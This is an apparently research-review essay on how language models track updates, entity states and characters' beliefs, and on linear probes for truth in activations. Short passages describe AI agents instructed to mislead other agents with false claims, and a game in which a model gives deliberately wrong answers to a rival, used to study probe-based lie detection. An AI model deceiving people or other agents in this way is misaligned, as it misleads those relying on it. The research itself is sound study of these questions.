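The plain update task doesn't show whether a model understands which statements change a value. Guo and colleagues also wrote dialogues in which an old value is mentioned again after the real update. In one, a user switches from visual learning to reading and later says that visual was an earlier choice "and is no longer current". Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual", while GPT-4o correctly answered "reading".

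Moving the reminder closer to the question, without changing the messages or the number of mentions, raised Qwen's rate of stale answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. Recency affected the answer even though the reminder explicitly labelled the value as out of date. GPT-4o gave no stale answers with the reminder in either position, so not all language models have this weakness.

A stronger test would also include a cancelled update, a stale value that appears more often than the current one, and questions about earlier times. Here is an example:

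- 08:00: The flight will leave from gate 3.
- 09:00: The gate changes to 7.
- 09:10: Staff put up signs for gate 7.
- 09:20: The first passengers reach gate 7.
- 10:00: The gate changes to 5.
- 11:00: The airline asks to move to gate 9, but the airport refuses.

| Question | Correct answer | First mentioned | Most often mentioned | Last mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which gate was assigned at 08:30? | 3 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
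| Which gate was assigned at 09:30? | 7 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Which gate is assigned now? | 5 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Which gate did the airline ask for? | 9 | 3 | 7 | 9 |

Each gate is the correct answer to one question, so any rule that ignores the question gets one in four right. A better rule is to choose the last gate mentioned before the time in the question. This rule gets the first two questions right but wrongly gives gate 9 as the current gate, because it counts a refused request as a change.

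But if every log ended with a refusal, a model could find the current gate by always choosing the second-to-last one. The airport should therefore accept the request in half the logs. In those logs, gate 9 is the current gate, and a question about 10:30 can replace the one about the airline's request. The test author would also need to swap the gate numbers between logs and vary which gate is repeated.

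The last-mention rule is also useless when log lines don't include the names of the items being tracked. In the hardest test by Guo and colleagues, 2,048 operations moved parcels around 16 slots, and a typical line identified the parcels only by their slots. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Opus's responses hit the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the final contents of the slots were in the prompt. In a smaller test, operations took effect only when a later line confirmed them. Opus got 12 of 17 right, compared with 16 of 17 when each effect appeared in the log where it happened. The difference is only four questions, but delayed confirmation is a useful way to separate the latest mention of a change from the change itself.

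### Repeated false claims

A repeated claim can be false from the start, unlike the earlier values in an update stream, which were once correct. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) studied conversations in which several AI agents were scheduling a meeting. Some agents had instructions to mislead the others and falsely claimed that a participant was travelling all week. In 220 cases where another agent had accepted the claim, the study removed selected messages from the conversation and asked that agent again.

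| Messages removed | False answers, % |
|---|---|
| None | 58 |
| The single most influential message | 50 |
| A group chosen by the study's method | 2 |
| The same number chosen at random | 41 |

Chidichimo identified the most influential message by measuring how much support for the false answer fell when each message was removed. Removing the most influential one had little effect because other messages made the same false claim. Removing all the messages that made the claim raised the agents' share of correct answers from 18% to 80%.

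This shows that several messages can each be enough to sustain a false answer, but not that repetition makes a claim more convincing. If one copy is enough, ten copies may have no more effect than one. To measure the effect of repetition, a researcher would have to vary the number of copies while keeping the wording, the source and the position of the last copy the same.

### Where a false claim appears

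Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, moved the same false claim around the prompt. The study used Qwen3.5-27B and 300 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven screening rounds. A note then named a wrong option, either alone or with a persuasive but false argument. Without a note, the model's error rate was about 1%.

A note without an argument caused the most errors when it came last. The error rate was 21.7% when the note followed the answer options and 10.9% when it was in the system message (the developer's instructions at the start of the prompt). Adding an argument reversed the pattern, with an error rate of 67.2% when the note came just before the question and 40.4% when it followed the options. Ni found the same reversal with an independently written prompt.

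Recency in the prompt therefore can't explain both results. One possible reason is that a transformer processes text in order, so an argument at the start can affect how the model represents the question and options, while an argument at the end can't. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and it covers only one model, with its built-in reasoning mode turned off.

Showing the model its own correct worked solution before the false note removed most of the effect of a bare note and about half the effect of a note with an argument. The solution helped whether the prompt presented it as the model's own work or as another participant's. When the earlier solution was wrong, showing it reduced the share of answers corrected by a bare correct note from 80% to 23%. An earlier solution can therefore preserve a wrong answer as well as a right one, and a test that shows only correct solutions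 would make this effect look like resistance to falsehood.

### Dates on search results

A prompt can also indicate how recent something is. Search systems sometimes use a language model to rank passages by relevance to a query, and the passages may carry publication dates. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether adding invented dates changes the ranking. Seven models first ranked 100 undated passages for each query. The researchers then dated the top passage 1926, the next 1927 and so on, up to 2025 for the last passage, and had the models rank them again.

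The average date of the top ten passages became later for every model, by between 0.8 and 4.8 years. Fang and colleagues interpret this as a preference for recent content. But the passages originally in the top ten had the ten oldest dates, so replacing any of them would make the average later. For example, swapping one with a passage 48 places lower makes the average 4.8 years later, whatever the reason for the swap. The shifts are statistically different from zero, but random reordering would also produce positive shifts.

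A second experiment has the same problem. Models chose which of two passages was more relevant, when human judges had rated both equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other one 2025, and asked again. On average, up to 25% of the choices changed, depending on the model. Some of these changes probably reflect a preference for newer dates, but when two passages are nearly tied, adding any text could change the choice. Since the chosen passage always got the older date, every change counted as a preference for the newer date.

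Giving both passages the same date would show how many choices change for other reasons. Giving the new date to the chosen passage would show whether the date itself matters, because a preference for newer content should produce fewer changes than identical dates do. The researchers would also need to separate queries by topic, because a newer date is useful evidence for a query about tax rates but not for one about the boiling point of water.

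### A single planted sentence

In a common test, often called a needle-in-a-haystack test, the tester hides one sentence in a long text and asks the model about it. For example, the tester might put "The code for the safe is 4417" in the middle of a book on gardening and ask for the code. The tester can then move the sentence around to measure whether accuracy depends on its position.

The planted sentence is easy to recognise because it is the only one about a safe, it shares words with the question, and it may contain the only four-digit number in the book. A model could find it by looking for whatever doesn't belong, without understanding the rest of the text. The cue here is that the correct answer is rare in the prompt, whereas in a news report the cue is that the main subject is named often.

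Wang and Sun object that tests derived from this one often mix the difficulty of finding a sentence with the difficulty of telling it apart from similar ones. The equal-length experiment by Guo and colleagues shows how much these difficulties can differ. Their prompts without updates resemble a planted-sentence test because they place one value of the variable among unrelated lines, and the larger models found that value every time in 320 lines. The same models made errors in equally long prompts that also contained 64 stale values of the variable. The experiment shows the effect of adding competing values, but not how much easier a planted sentence is to find because it is out of place.

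To measure how much a model relies on the planted sentence standing out, a tester could put the sentence about the safe in the gardening book and then ask about an ordinary detail, such as the recommended planting depth for tulips. If the depth is also a number, a model that looks for the odd sentence would answer with the safe's code, "4417". The tester could also hide the same sentence in a locksmith's records, among other safes and their codes, where it would have the same wording and position but no longer stand out.

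## Tracking changing situations and other people's beliefs

In an update stream, each new value replaces the old one, so the last value mentioned is always the current one. Most stories are less regular. A character may put a second object in a box without taking out the first, take out one of two objects, or move something while someone else is away. The right answer then depends on how each event changed the situation, and sometimes on who saw it.

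### Objects in boxes

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, tested whether models can track changing situations, using short texts about seven boxes. Each text first lists what the boxes contain, then describes up to 12 operations that put objects into boxes, remove them or move them between boxes. The model then has to complete a sentence about the contents of one box.

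*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* uses a version of this task. In its sample item, the apple starts in Box 0, the peach in Box 1, the clock and the jar in Box 2, and the television in Box 3, with one object in each of the other three boxes. The operations then put a watch into Box 1, remove the jar from Box 2 and move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The table compares the true contents of four boxes with the answers three simple rules would give.

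| Box | True contents | Opening description | Last object mentioned with the box | All objects mentioned with the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | apple | apple | apple |
| 1 | peach, watch, apple | peach | apple | peach, watch, apple |
| 2 | clock | clock, jar | jar | clock, jar |
| 3 | television | television | television | television |

Copying the opening description works for Box 3 because no operation affected it. One operation can change at most two boxes, so after the first operation, copying still gives the right answer for at least five of the seven. A tester therefore has to group the questions by how many operations affected the box. That isn't enough for Box 1, where listing every object mentioned with the box gives the right answer because nothing was removed from it. Boxes 0 and 2 are the only ones on which all three rules fail.

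Kim and Schuster allowed for this by comparing models with a baseline that guesses at random from the objects mentioned with the box. This baseline is fairly demanding. If it picked every subset of those objects equally often, it would be right about Box 2 a quarter of the time, whereas guessing in the same way from all nine objects in the text would be right once in 512 tries.

In the original texts, the opening description had the same form as the question, as in "Box 1 contains the apple", so an induction head could produce the answer by copying what had followed "Box 1 contains the" earlier. The newer study used "The apple is in Box 1" instead, which prevents this copying but not the other rules.

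With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B listed exactly the right contents 91% of the time after one operation on the box in question, and 57% of the time after seven. CodeLlama-13B, the model used for most of the study's internal analyses, was given no examples and was right only 13% of the time after one operation, even with empty boxes excluded. However, the first object it named was right for 91% of items with a single addition and 84% of items with a single removal. The researchers ran most of their analyses on items that passed this easier check, so the results better explain how the model finds one correct object than how it lists everything in a box.

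### What the activations contain at the question

A model could track the contents of all seven boxes as it reads, or it could gather information about one box only after the question names it. To test this, the researchers trained probes on the activations at the last word of the prompt. One set predicted where each object was, choosing among the seven boxes and "nowhere". A second set predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the question. A third predicted whether the text had mentioned each object.

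For objects that appeared in the text, CodeLlama's whole-situation probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. The probes for the queried box reached nearly 90%, compared with a chance level that the researchers put at 50%. The mention probes, which serve as a control, were also accurate, which shows that the activations keep information about objects in other boxes. However, the whole-situation probes could not recover which box each of those objects was in.

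The 50% chance level makes the result for the queried box look better than it is. An object is in at most one of the seven boxes, so a probe that always answered "not in this box" would be right at least 86% of the time if the questions covered all the boxes equally. The researchers acknowledge this problem and also report that the probes found 63% of the objects that were in the queried box, and that 57% of the objects the probes identified as being in the box were really there. If the activations contained only information about which objects the text mentioned, about one in seven of these identifications would be correct, so they clearly contain more than that.

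The low score for the whole situation also fits this account. A probe that could decode only the contents of the queried box and performed at chance on the rest would score about 25%, because one object in seven is in that box and about an eighth of the others would be placed correctly by chance.

Probes at the box numbers inside the operations did much worse. Only 13% of the objects they identified were in the box at that point, roughly the rate expected from picking objects just because they had been mentioned. CodeLlama therefore seems to work out what a box contains after the question names that box.

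Probes for earlier states of the box worked best in about the same layers as probes for the final state, and Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. If the model processed the operations one at a time, with earlier layers working out earlier states, probes for those states should have worked best in earlier layers. The researchers conclude that the models gather the relevant operations in parallel. They suggest that the task encourages this, because every operation names its objects and the model can retrieve the names directly.

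### A removal that applies to every box

The model processes an added object much as it processes the opening description. The researchers traced this process by replacing the outputs of individual attention heads, which pass information between tokens, with outputs from a text about other objects. Some heads connect an object's position in the text to a box number. Others retrieve that position when the question repeats the number, and a third group copies the object at that position. When the researchers transferred only position information from a text that listed the objects in a different order, the model named the object in the corresponding position.

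Copying can't explain how models handle removals, because the removed object is still in the text. The researchers therefore measured how a removal changed each object's score at the end of the prompt. The removal raised most objects' scores, but it raised the removed object's score much less, so that object fell behind the others. A similar but smaller effect appeared even when the object was removed from a different box than the one in the question.

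Probes found information about the removal at two places in the sentence, the object's name and the box number. When the researchers erased this information at the object's name, the model named the removed object again, but erasing it at the box number did not have this effect. The model seems to mark the object as removed without using the information about which box it left.

This shortcut causes no errors on the original texts because each object is in only one box, so checking whether an object was removed from any box gives the same answers as checking whether it was removed from the box in question. The researchers wrote 300 items for each of three situations in which the two checks give different answers, and recorded how often the model left out the object mentioned in a removal.

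| Text and question | Correct answer | Object left out, CodeLlama-13B | Object left out, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | hat | 84% | 49% |
| One pill is in Box 0. A jar and another pill are in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | jar, pill | 56% | 27% |
| The apple is in Box 0 and the peach in Box 1. Remove the peach, then put it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | apple, peach | 62% | 1% |

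These results support the explanation well, because the researchers predicted the failures from the model's activations before they looked for them. But the removal may not have caused every omission. On ordinary items with one addition, CodeLlama named only 66% of the correct objects, so it often omits objects anyway. The first situation also contains an impossible instruction, which some readers would take as a mistake for "Remove the hat from Box 3".

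Erasing the removal mark helps to settle this. At the most effective layer, it brought the missing object back in 66% of CodeLlama's failures in the first situation and 73% in the second. It helped in only 24% of failures in the third, probably because the model also has to get the order of the two operations right. Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed in the third situation, so larger models don't necessarily treat a removal as permanent.

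### Stories about false beliefs

Just as a model must apply a removal to the right box, in some stories it must apply an event to the right person's beliefs. Psychologists study this ability with the false-belief task. A character puts an object somewhere and leaves, another character moves it, and the question is where the first character thinks it is. The correct answer is the object's old location. In the simplest version, that is also the first location mentioned, so a model could succeed by choosing the first location.

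*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) uses stories that prevent this. In one, David stores wine in the garage and takes a drink from the fridge. Marta later moves the wine to the fridge, either while David is out or while he watches. The story ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the model has to choose between the garage and the fridge.

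The story includes the drink so that it can mention the fridge before Marta moves the wine, which makes each place appear exactly twice. David can store the wine before or after he takes the drink, and Marta can move the wine "out of the garage and into the fridge" or "into the fridge from the garage". The four possible orders of mention are therefore garage-fridge-garage-fridge, garage-fridge-fridge-garage, and the same two with the places swapped.

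Crossing the four orders with two states of David's knowledge and two endings gives 16 versions of each story, so the 12 basic stories give 192 passages. The table shows how five fixed rules would score.

| Rule | David saw the move, % correct | David was away, % correct | All stories, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place mentioned | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Last place mentioned | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Place mentioned most often | tie | tie | tie |
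| Where the wine is now | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Where the wine was at first | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The last two rows show why the test needs stories in which David sees the move. A model that always chose the original place would get a perfect score on a test made only of false-belief stories.

The original study tested GPT-3, which chose the right place in 74.5% of the passages. Smaller versions did no better than chance. Which place the story mentioned last had no significant effect on GPT-3's answers, but the model was more likely to choose the original place when the story mentioned that place first. This preference could not have produced the score because the design was balanced.

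People scored 82.7% after the researchers excluded 513 of 1,156 participants for failing to say correctly where the object was at the start and end. Most of these wrong answers named neither place, which suggests inattention. Without the exclusions, people who named one of the two places were right 73.1% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-3. GPT-3 answered both of those factual questions correctly for only 86% of the passages, so applying the exclusions only to people gives them an advantage over the model.

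### Results from 41 open models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the same passages to 41 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen families. The character's knowledge had a statistically significant effect on the answers of 14 models, always in the right direction. The study could easily have missed small effects in the other models, because it used only 12 basic stories and corrected for testing 41 models.

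Average accuracy was 56.4%. The best models were versions of OLMo 2 13B, which matched GPT-3's 74.5%. Accuracy was about eight percentage points higher for a tenfold increase in parameters. Seven larger models that the researchers ran separately were all sensitive to the character's knowledge, but none scored above 73.4%. The sample contained no leading closed models, so we can't tell from it how well the strongest current systems would do.

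The study also found that models were more likely to choose the original place when the ending used "thinks" than when it described where the character goes to look. People showed the same bias, and its size was near the middle of the models' range. But what the character knew affected people's choices much more than it affected those of any of the 41 models.

The bias plausibly comes from ordinary text. A writer who says that David "thinks" the wine is in the garage often means that he could be wrong, since "knows" would otherwise be the natural verb. The researchers suggest that models can learn this association from how people use the word. A model could then treat "thinks" as a cue for false belief, which would improve its score on a test that used only false-belief stories ending in "thinks".

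### Following the models through training

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested OLMo 2 and Pythia models at different points in training. The Pythia models stayed near chance at every size. The larger OLMo 2 models, which trained on more than ten times as much text, improved only late in the first stage of pretraining. The smallest OLMo 2 model also trained on trillions of tokens but did not improve in the same way, so neither size nor the amount of text was enough alone.

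The next table shows how often OLMo 2 13B chose the original place, calculated from its average accuracies over pretraining. A perfect reader would always choose the original place when the character was away during the move, and never when the character saw it.

| Ending | Character was away, % original place | Character saw the move, % original place |
|---|---|---|
| "thinks" | 67.5 | 49.7 |
| "goes to get" | 29.5 | 21.9 |

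Changing what the character knew moved these figures by 18 points in the first row and 8 in the second. Changing the wording of the ending moved them by 38 points in the first column and 28 in the second. Averaged over pretraining, the wording therefore affected the model's choices more than the character's knowledge did. These averages include early copies of the model, so they understate what it could do at the end. In the hardest condition, where the character was away and the ending didn't contain "thinks", the final copy did slightly better than chance. Later training on instructions and human preferences improved accuracy most in that condition but left it almost unchanged on the "thinks" endings.

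#### Asking about the other character

Another test used the same stories but asked about the character who moved the object, such as Marta. She always knows where the wine is, so the right answer is always the new place. OLMo 2 13B still favoured the original place after "Marta thinks". It also gave the original place more probability when David had been away, although his absence doesn't affect what Marta knows.

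This suggests that the model detected a false belief in the story but did not reliably attribute it to the right person. A rule such as "if someone was away during the move, choose the original place" would do well on the main test and fail here. The removal mark in the box task has the same weakness, since it records that something happened to an object but not which box was involved.

Rivière and colleagues also asked plain questions about the events. The model learned to say where the object started and ended up before it learned to answer questions about beliefs, and its answers about location were more accurate. It could also name the person who moved the object, but when asked who had first put it in its original place, it tended to name the mover. Rewording the questions so that they differed as little as possible did not remove this bias. Repetition and recency don't explain it either,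 at least in the sample stories, where the other character's name appears more often and later.

### Believed colours and actual colours

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used shorter texts in which the order of the clauses is easy to randomise. In one kind, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. The model has to say what colour Carol thinks the cup is. A model that always repeats the last colour will be right only when Carol saw the second painter.

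Qwen2.5-3B scored 87% on these texts, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the two orders, so its overall score partly reflected recency. With four worked examples in the prompt, its overall accuracy was the same but no longer depended on the order. Three models with 7 billion parameters did well in both orders without examples.

A second control uses two colours so that a model can't succeed by repeating the only one mentioned. The text states that Ben thinks the cup is blue and that Anna knows it is red, and the question is what Anna thinks Ben thinks. One model with 3 billion parameters scored 94% on a version with one colour, but copying was enough there, so the score is almost no evidence that the model tracks beliefs. On the two-colour items it scored 28%, well below the 50% expected from choosing between the colours at random, because it tended to give the cup's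 actual colour.

However, a low score on this task doesn't always mean that the model lacks the ability. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9% before instruction training and 94% after. When Steele and colleagues gave the version without instruction training a prompt that split the question into two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, its accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

#### Whose colour the model reports

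The researchers then looked for where a model separates a belief from a fact. They used texts saying that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red, again with the clauses in random order. For this they used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Those without instruction training needed a few worked examples, because they otherwise tended to rely on recency and get the actual colour wrong.

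The first intervention copied a small part of the activations from a text with a different colour. The researchers had trained a procedure to find the part that best controlled the answer about Anna's belief. After this part was copied, the model answered with the other text's colour. But the same part also controlled answers about the real cup, with 87% to 95% of its usual effect in the three main models. This part seems to hold a colour without controlling whether the model treats it as believed or actual.

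A different part of the activations, at the end of the question, determines whether the model gives the colour Anna believed the cup to be or its actual colour. To test this, the researchers copied in activations from texts about another object with a third colour, such as green. Activations from a text about a belief always made the model give the colour Anna believed the cup to be, and those from a text about a fact always made it give the actual colour. The model never gave the third colour, which it would have done if the copied activations simply carried a colour.

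Steele and colleagues call these parts routers. The routers for beliefs and facts are largely separate, and each had little effect when the researchers used it in place of the other. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B lowered its accuracy on beliefs from 96% to zero, and removing the fact router lowered accuracy on facts from 100% to 2%. Removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect, so the model probably uses the routers in its normal processing.

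When a question was already about a belief, adding activations from another belief text should have changed nothing, but in the Qwen models it sometimes disrupted the answer. The texts also come from a few templates and use a small set of colours. Within these limits, the result is stronger evidence than accuracy alone that the models distinguish the two colours by what the question is about. As in the box task, the model selects the relevant information when it reaches the question.

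### What the stories still confound

The stories about David and Marta balance the places but not all the other words. In the sample passages, "watches" appears only when the character knows about the move, and phrases like "while David is gone" appear only when he doesn't. A model could choose the new place after "watches" and the original place otherwise. This rule makes some sense, because people learn most of what they know about such events by seeing them, but it is narrower than working out what David knows.

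The painting texts allow a similar shortcut. If Carol "sees Anna but not Ben", a model can take the name after "sees" and give the colour next to that name. Randomising the order doesn't affect this rule. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer 99% of the time, but either the rule or an inference about her belief could explain that result.

Better stories would separate the verb from the knowledge, as these four do. In all of them, the wine starts in the garage.

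| Story | Where David thinks the wine is | Answer from "watches" or "goes out" |
|---|---|---|
| David watches Marta move the wine to the fridge. | fridge | fridge |
| David watches television upstairs. Marta moves the wine to the fridge. | garage | fridge |
| David goes out. Marta moves the wine to the fridge and sends him a photo of it there. | fridge | garage |
| David goes out. Marta moves the wine to the fridge. | garage | garage |

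The verb now gives the right answer in only half the stories. A larger set would need several ways of learning about the move and several ways of missing it, or the photo would become the new cue. Trott and colleagues (2022) recommend such variety, following Halina's proposal for animal research. If a subject responds in the same way to closed eyes, a barrier and a turned head, a rule about any one of them can't explain its behaviour.

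The plot may also be a cue. The researchers wrote new stories so that GPT-3 could not have memorised them, but they used the standard plot of a test that psychologists have discussed in print since 1983, in which a character puts an object somewhere, leaves, and returns after it has been moved. A model could have learned from those discussions to answer that the character will look in the original place. This habit would give the wrong answer on the true-belief stories, which limits how much it can raise the total score, but those stories can't show how much of the success on false beliefs came from it.

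Changing the type of story can also reveal a weakness. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88% on one version of the question about what Anna thinks Ben thinks. When Steele and colleagues asked the same kind of question about an object that someone had moved, the model scored between 57% and 65%. Its accuracy on these questions differed by 60 to 70 points depending on which place the text mentioned first, so it was mostly choosing by the order of mention.

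## What probes and interventions show about the model's internal use of truth

Besides testing a model's answers, researchers look for truth in its activations. They fit a probe to statements labelled true or false and test it on other statements. If the probe does well, the activations contain something that correlates with truth in those statements. But true statements tend to be more familiar than false ones, so the probe may be detecting familiarity instead.

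### Fitting and scoring a truth probe

The researcher gives the model many statements, about half of them false, and records the activations at the last token of each. This gives a list of numbers for every statement, often thousands of numbers long. A linear probe is another list of the same length, called a direction. To score a statement, the researcher multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

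score = θ₁h₁ + θ₂h₂ + … + θ_d h_d

Here h is the activations and θ is the direction. A positive score counts as "true" and a negative one as "false".

Researchers commonly choose the direction in one of two ways. Logistic regression finds the direction that makes the correct labels most probable, where the probability of "true" is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The difference-of-means method subtracts the average activation for the false statements from the average for the true ones.

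Researchers report either accuracy or the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every false statement scored higher than every true one.

The table shows how familiarity can distort a probe's results. In this invented model, the first activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is 3 for familiar statements and −3 for unfamiliar ones.

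| Statement | Activations | Score, probe fitted on agreeing items only | Score, probe fitted on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, familiar | (1, 3) | 20 | 2 |
| False, unfamiliar | (−1, −3) | −20 | −2 |
| True, unfamiliar | (1, −3) | −16 | 2 |
| False, familiar | (−1, 3) | 16 | −2 |

If the researcher fits the probe only to the agreeing items in the first two rows, the difference of means is (2, 6), which depends mostly on familiarity. The probe then classifies new statements of these two kinds perfectly but gets every conflict item wrong. If the researcher instead fits it to equal numbers of all four kinds, familiarity averages out, the direction is (2, 0), and the probe classifies every statement correctly. The model's activations are the same in both cases.

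### Early probes and familiar statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, fitted probes to 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. The probes were small neural networks instead of single directions, and each was fitted on five topics and tested on the sixth so that it couldn't succeed by learning topic-specific words. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B. On the OPT statements, a network of the same design given activations from the older model BERT was right only 54% of the time.

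Azaria and Mitchell argued that a probe was more reliable than the probability a model gives to a sentence, because that probability also depends on the sentence's length and how common its words are. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes the probes themselves as correlating with length and word frequency, but Azaria and Mitchell reported that correlation for sentence probability.

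Their probes could still use familiarity as a cue. For most topics, they made false statements by taking a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". The true and false versions use similar words, but hydrogen appears with 1 far more often than with 34 in ordinary text. True pairings are more common in every topic, so testing on a new topic doesn't remove this cue.

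The method can also make statements with common values more likely to be true. Suppose half the companies in a table are American and the rest come from many countries. "United States" would appear in half of the true statements but only about a quarter of the false ones, because it can't be a false value for an American company. A rule that labelled a statement true only if it contained "United States" would be right about 62% of the time. A probe fitted on other topics could learn a general version of this rule, which favours common values.

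Negated statements put familiarity and truth in conflict. "Paris is not in France" is false, although Paris and France often appear together. *Truth is Universal* (2024) notes that Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier only on affirmative statements, and that Levinstein and Herrmann found that this classifier failed on negated ones.

### Separating truth from likelihood

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built sets of simple statements in which they could measure the overlap between truth and likelihood. The table gives the correlation between the statements' truth and the log-probabilities LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them.

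| Statements | Correlation |
|---|---|
| A city is in a country | 0.85 |
| A city is not in a country | −0.63 |
| A Spanish word means an English word | 0.95 |
| A Spanish word does not mean an English word | −0.89 |

A probe that had learned only likelihood would do well on the affirmative statements and very badly on the negated ones. Researchers tested such a probe directly by fitting one to 10,000 texts that stated no facts and ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. It was accurate on the affirmative Spanish statements but worse than chance on some other sets, especially those in which true statements tended to be less likely than false ones.

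The truth probes did better. Adding negated statements about cities to the data used to fit them improved their accuracy on other datasets, mainly on negated Spanish statements. A linear probe couldn't do this using only a statement's familiarity and whether it contains "not", because it would have to call familiar affirmative statements and unfamiliar negated ones true, and no weighted sum of those two properties can do that. The model must therefore have combined the two properties, or computed truth in some other way, before the layer where the probe was applied.

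Probes fitted on number comparisons with "larger" and "smaller", such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were also over 95% accurate on the affirmative Spanish statements in the two larger models. The topics share almost no vocabulary, so this is good evidence that the probes had learned something general. But truth and likelihood nearly always coincide in those Spanish statements, so the result doesn't show that the probes had learned truth instead of likelihood.

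The results were less encouraging for smaller models. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false statements that one number is larger than another was the opposite of the direction for statements that one is smaller, while LLaMA-2-70B had one direction for both. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models, and earlier layers of larger ones, may represent something more like "close association" than truth. They also chose uncontroversial statements, so their results can't distinguish truth from common belief. The result from the small network that learned to detect whether a statement matched the usual answer is ambiguous in the same way.

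### Probes on new datasets and unfamiliar wording

A probe can also fail when the type of question changes. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted a linear probe to *TruthfulQA*, the set of questions about common misconceptions. Its accuracy was 82% on held-out *TruthfulQA* questions but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. A probe fitted on more than 40 datasets reached about 70% on types of task it had not been fitted on. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, and ten examples from each dataset were enough for good results.

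This suggests that the activations contain something shared across tasks, but it might not be truth. When a dataset had no false answers, Liu and colleagues often had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 write convincing ones, while the correct answers came from the original dataset. A probe could therefore have learned to recognise text written by a model, which would help with any dataset made this way.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed how statements were written and fitted new probes to each version. They added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order, negated the statements, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar the wording was by its perplexity:

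perplexity = e^(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

The probes for Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements. As typos and changes in punctuation and word order raised the perplexity, true and false statements became harder to separate. The same happened on three other datasets and, to varying degrees, in most of the ten models. Asking the models directly whether a statement was true also worked less well.

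Haller and colleagues conclude that truth representations depend on a superficial resemblance to the training text. The probes' AUROC clearly fell, but that doesn't mean the probes detect familiarity instead of truth. Typos make both true and false statements less familiar, so they don't favour either label. They may prevent the model from recognising what a statement is about. Translation also lowered the AUROC sharply without a measurable rise in perplexity, so unfamiliar wording can't explain the whole decline.

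Negation barely reduced the probes' performance when the researchers fitted new probes to the negated statements. The earlier probes may therefore have failed on negation because of what they learned from affirmative statements, while the activations still separated true negated statements from false ones.

### How context changes truth directions

The truth of a statement can depend on what comes before it. Schouten and colleagues tested whether probes account for this. In one example, a description of a picture in which children play in water is followed by the statement "The children are wet." The description should raise the probe's estimate that the statement is true. The probes generally responded to such context, but they also responded to unrelated sentences and even random characters, which should have made no difference.

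Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how context changes the truth direction itself. They asked four models to write in support of a statement or against it, with and without a relevant passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activations before the false response from those before the true one. They then measured the angle between the resulting directions with context (v_c) and without it (v_n):

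angle = arccos(v_c · v_n / (|v_c| |v_n|))

An angle of 0° means the directions are the same, and 90° means they are unrelated. The average angle was close to 90° in early layers, fell in the middle layers, and then either levelled off or rose again. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. Context also usually increased the distance between the activations for true and false responses.

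These angles would be the same if the directions had nothing to do with truth. The true response always supports a true statement and opposes a false one. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement reverses both of its directions, so the angle between them doesn't change. The measurements therefore show how context affects the difference between supporting and opposing a statement. Adarsh and colleagues also fitted probes for truth and changed the models' answers by adding these directions to the activations, but the angles alone can't separate truth from the instruction.

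### When truth and the prescribed answer are the same

A probe cannot separate two labels that agree on every example used to fit it, just as a test cannot separate two cues that agree on every item. Jayabahu (2026) calls this problem perfect aliasing and studies it with a simple game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then a user asks for it. The model is supposed to give the true bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival.

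| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

To detect lies, a researcher might fit a truth probe while the model is honest, then use it when the model may be deceptive. In this game, that means fitting the probe on allies and testing it on rivals. But the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical for allies, so fitting a probe to either one uses the same activations and labels and produces the same probe.

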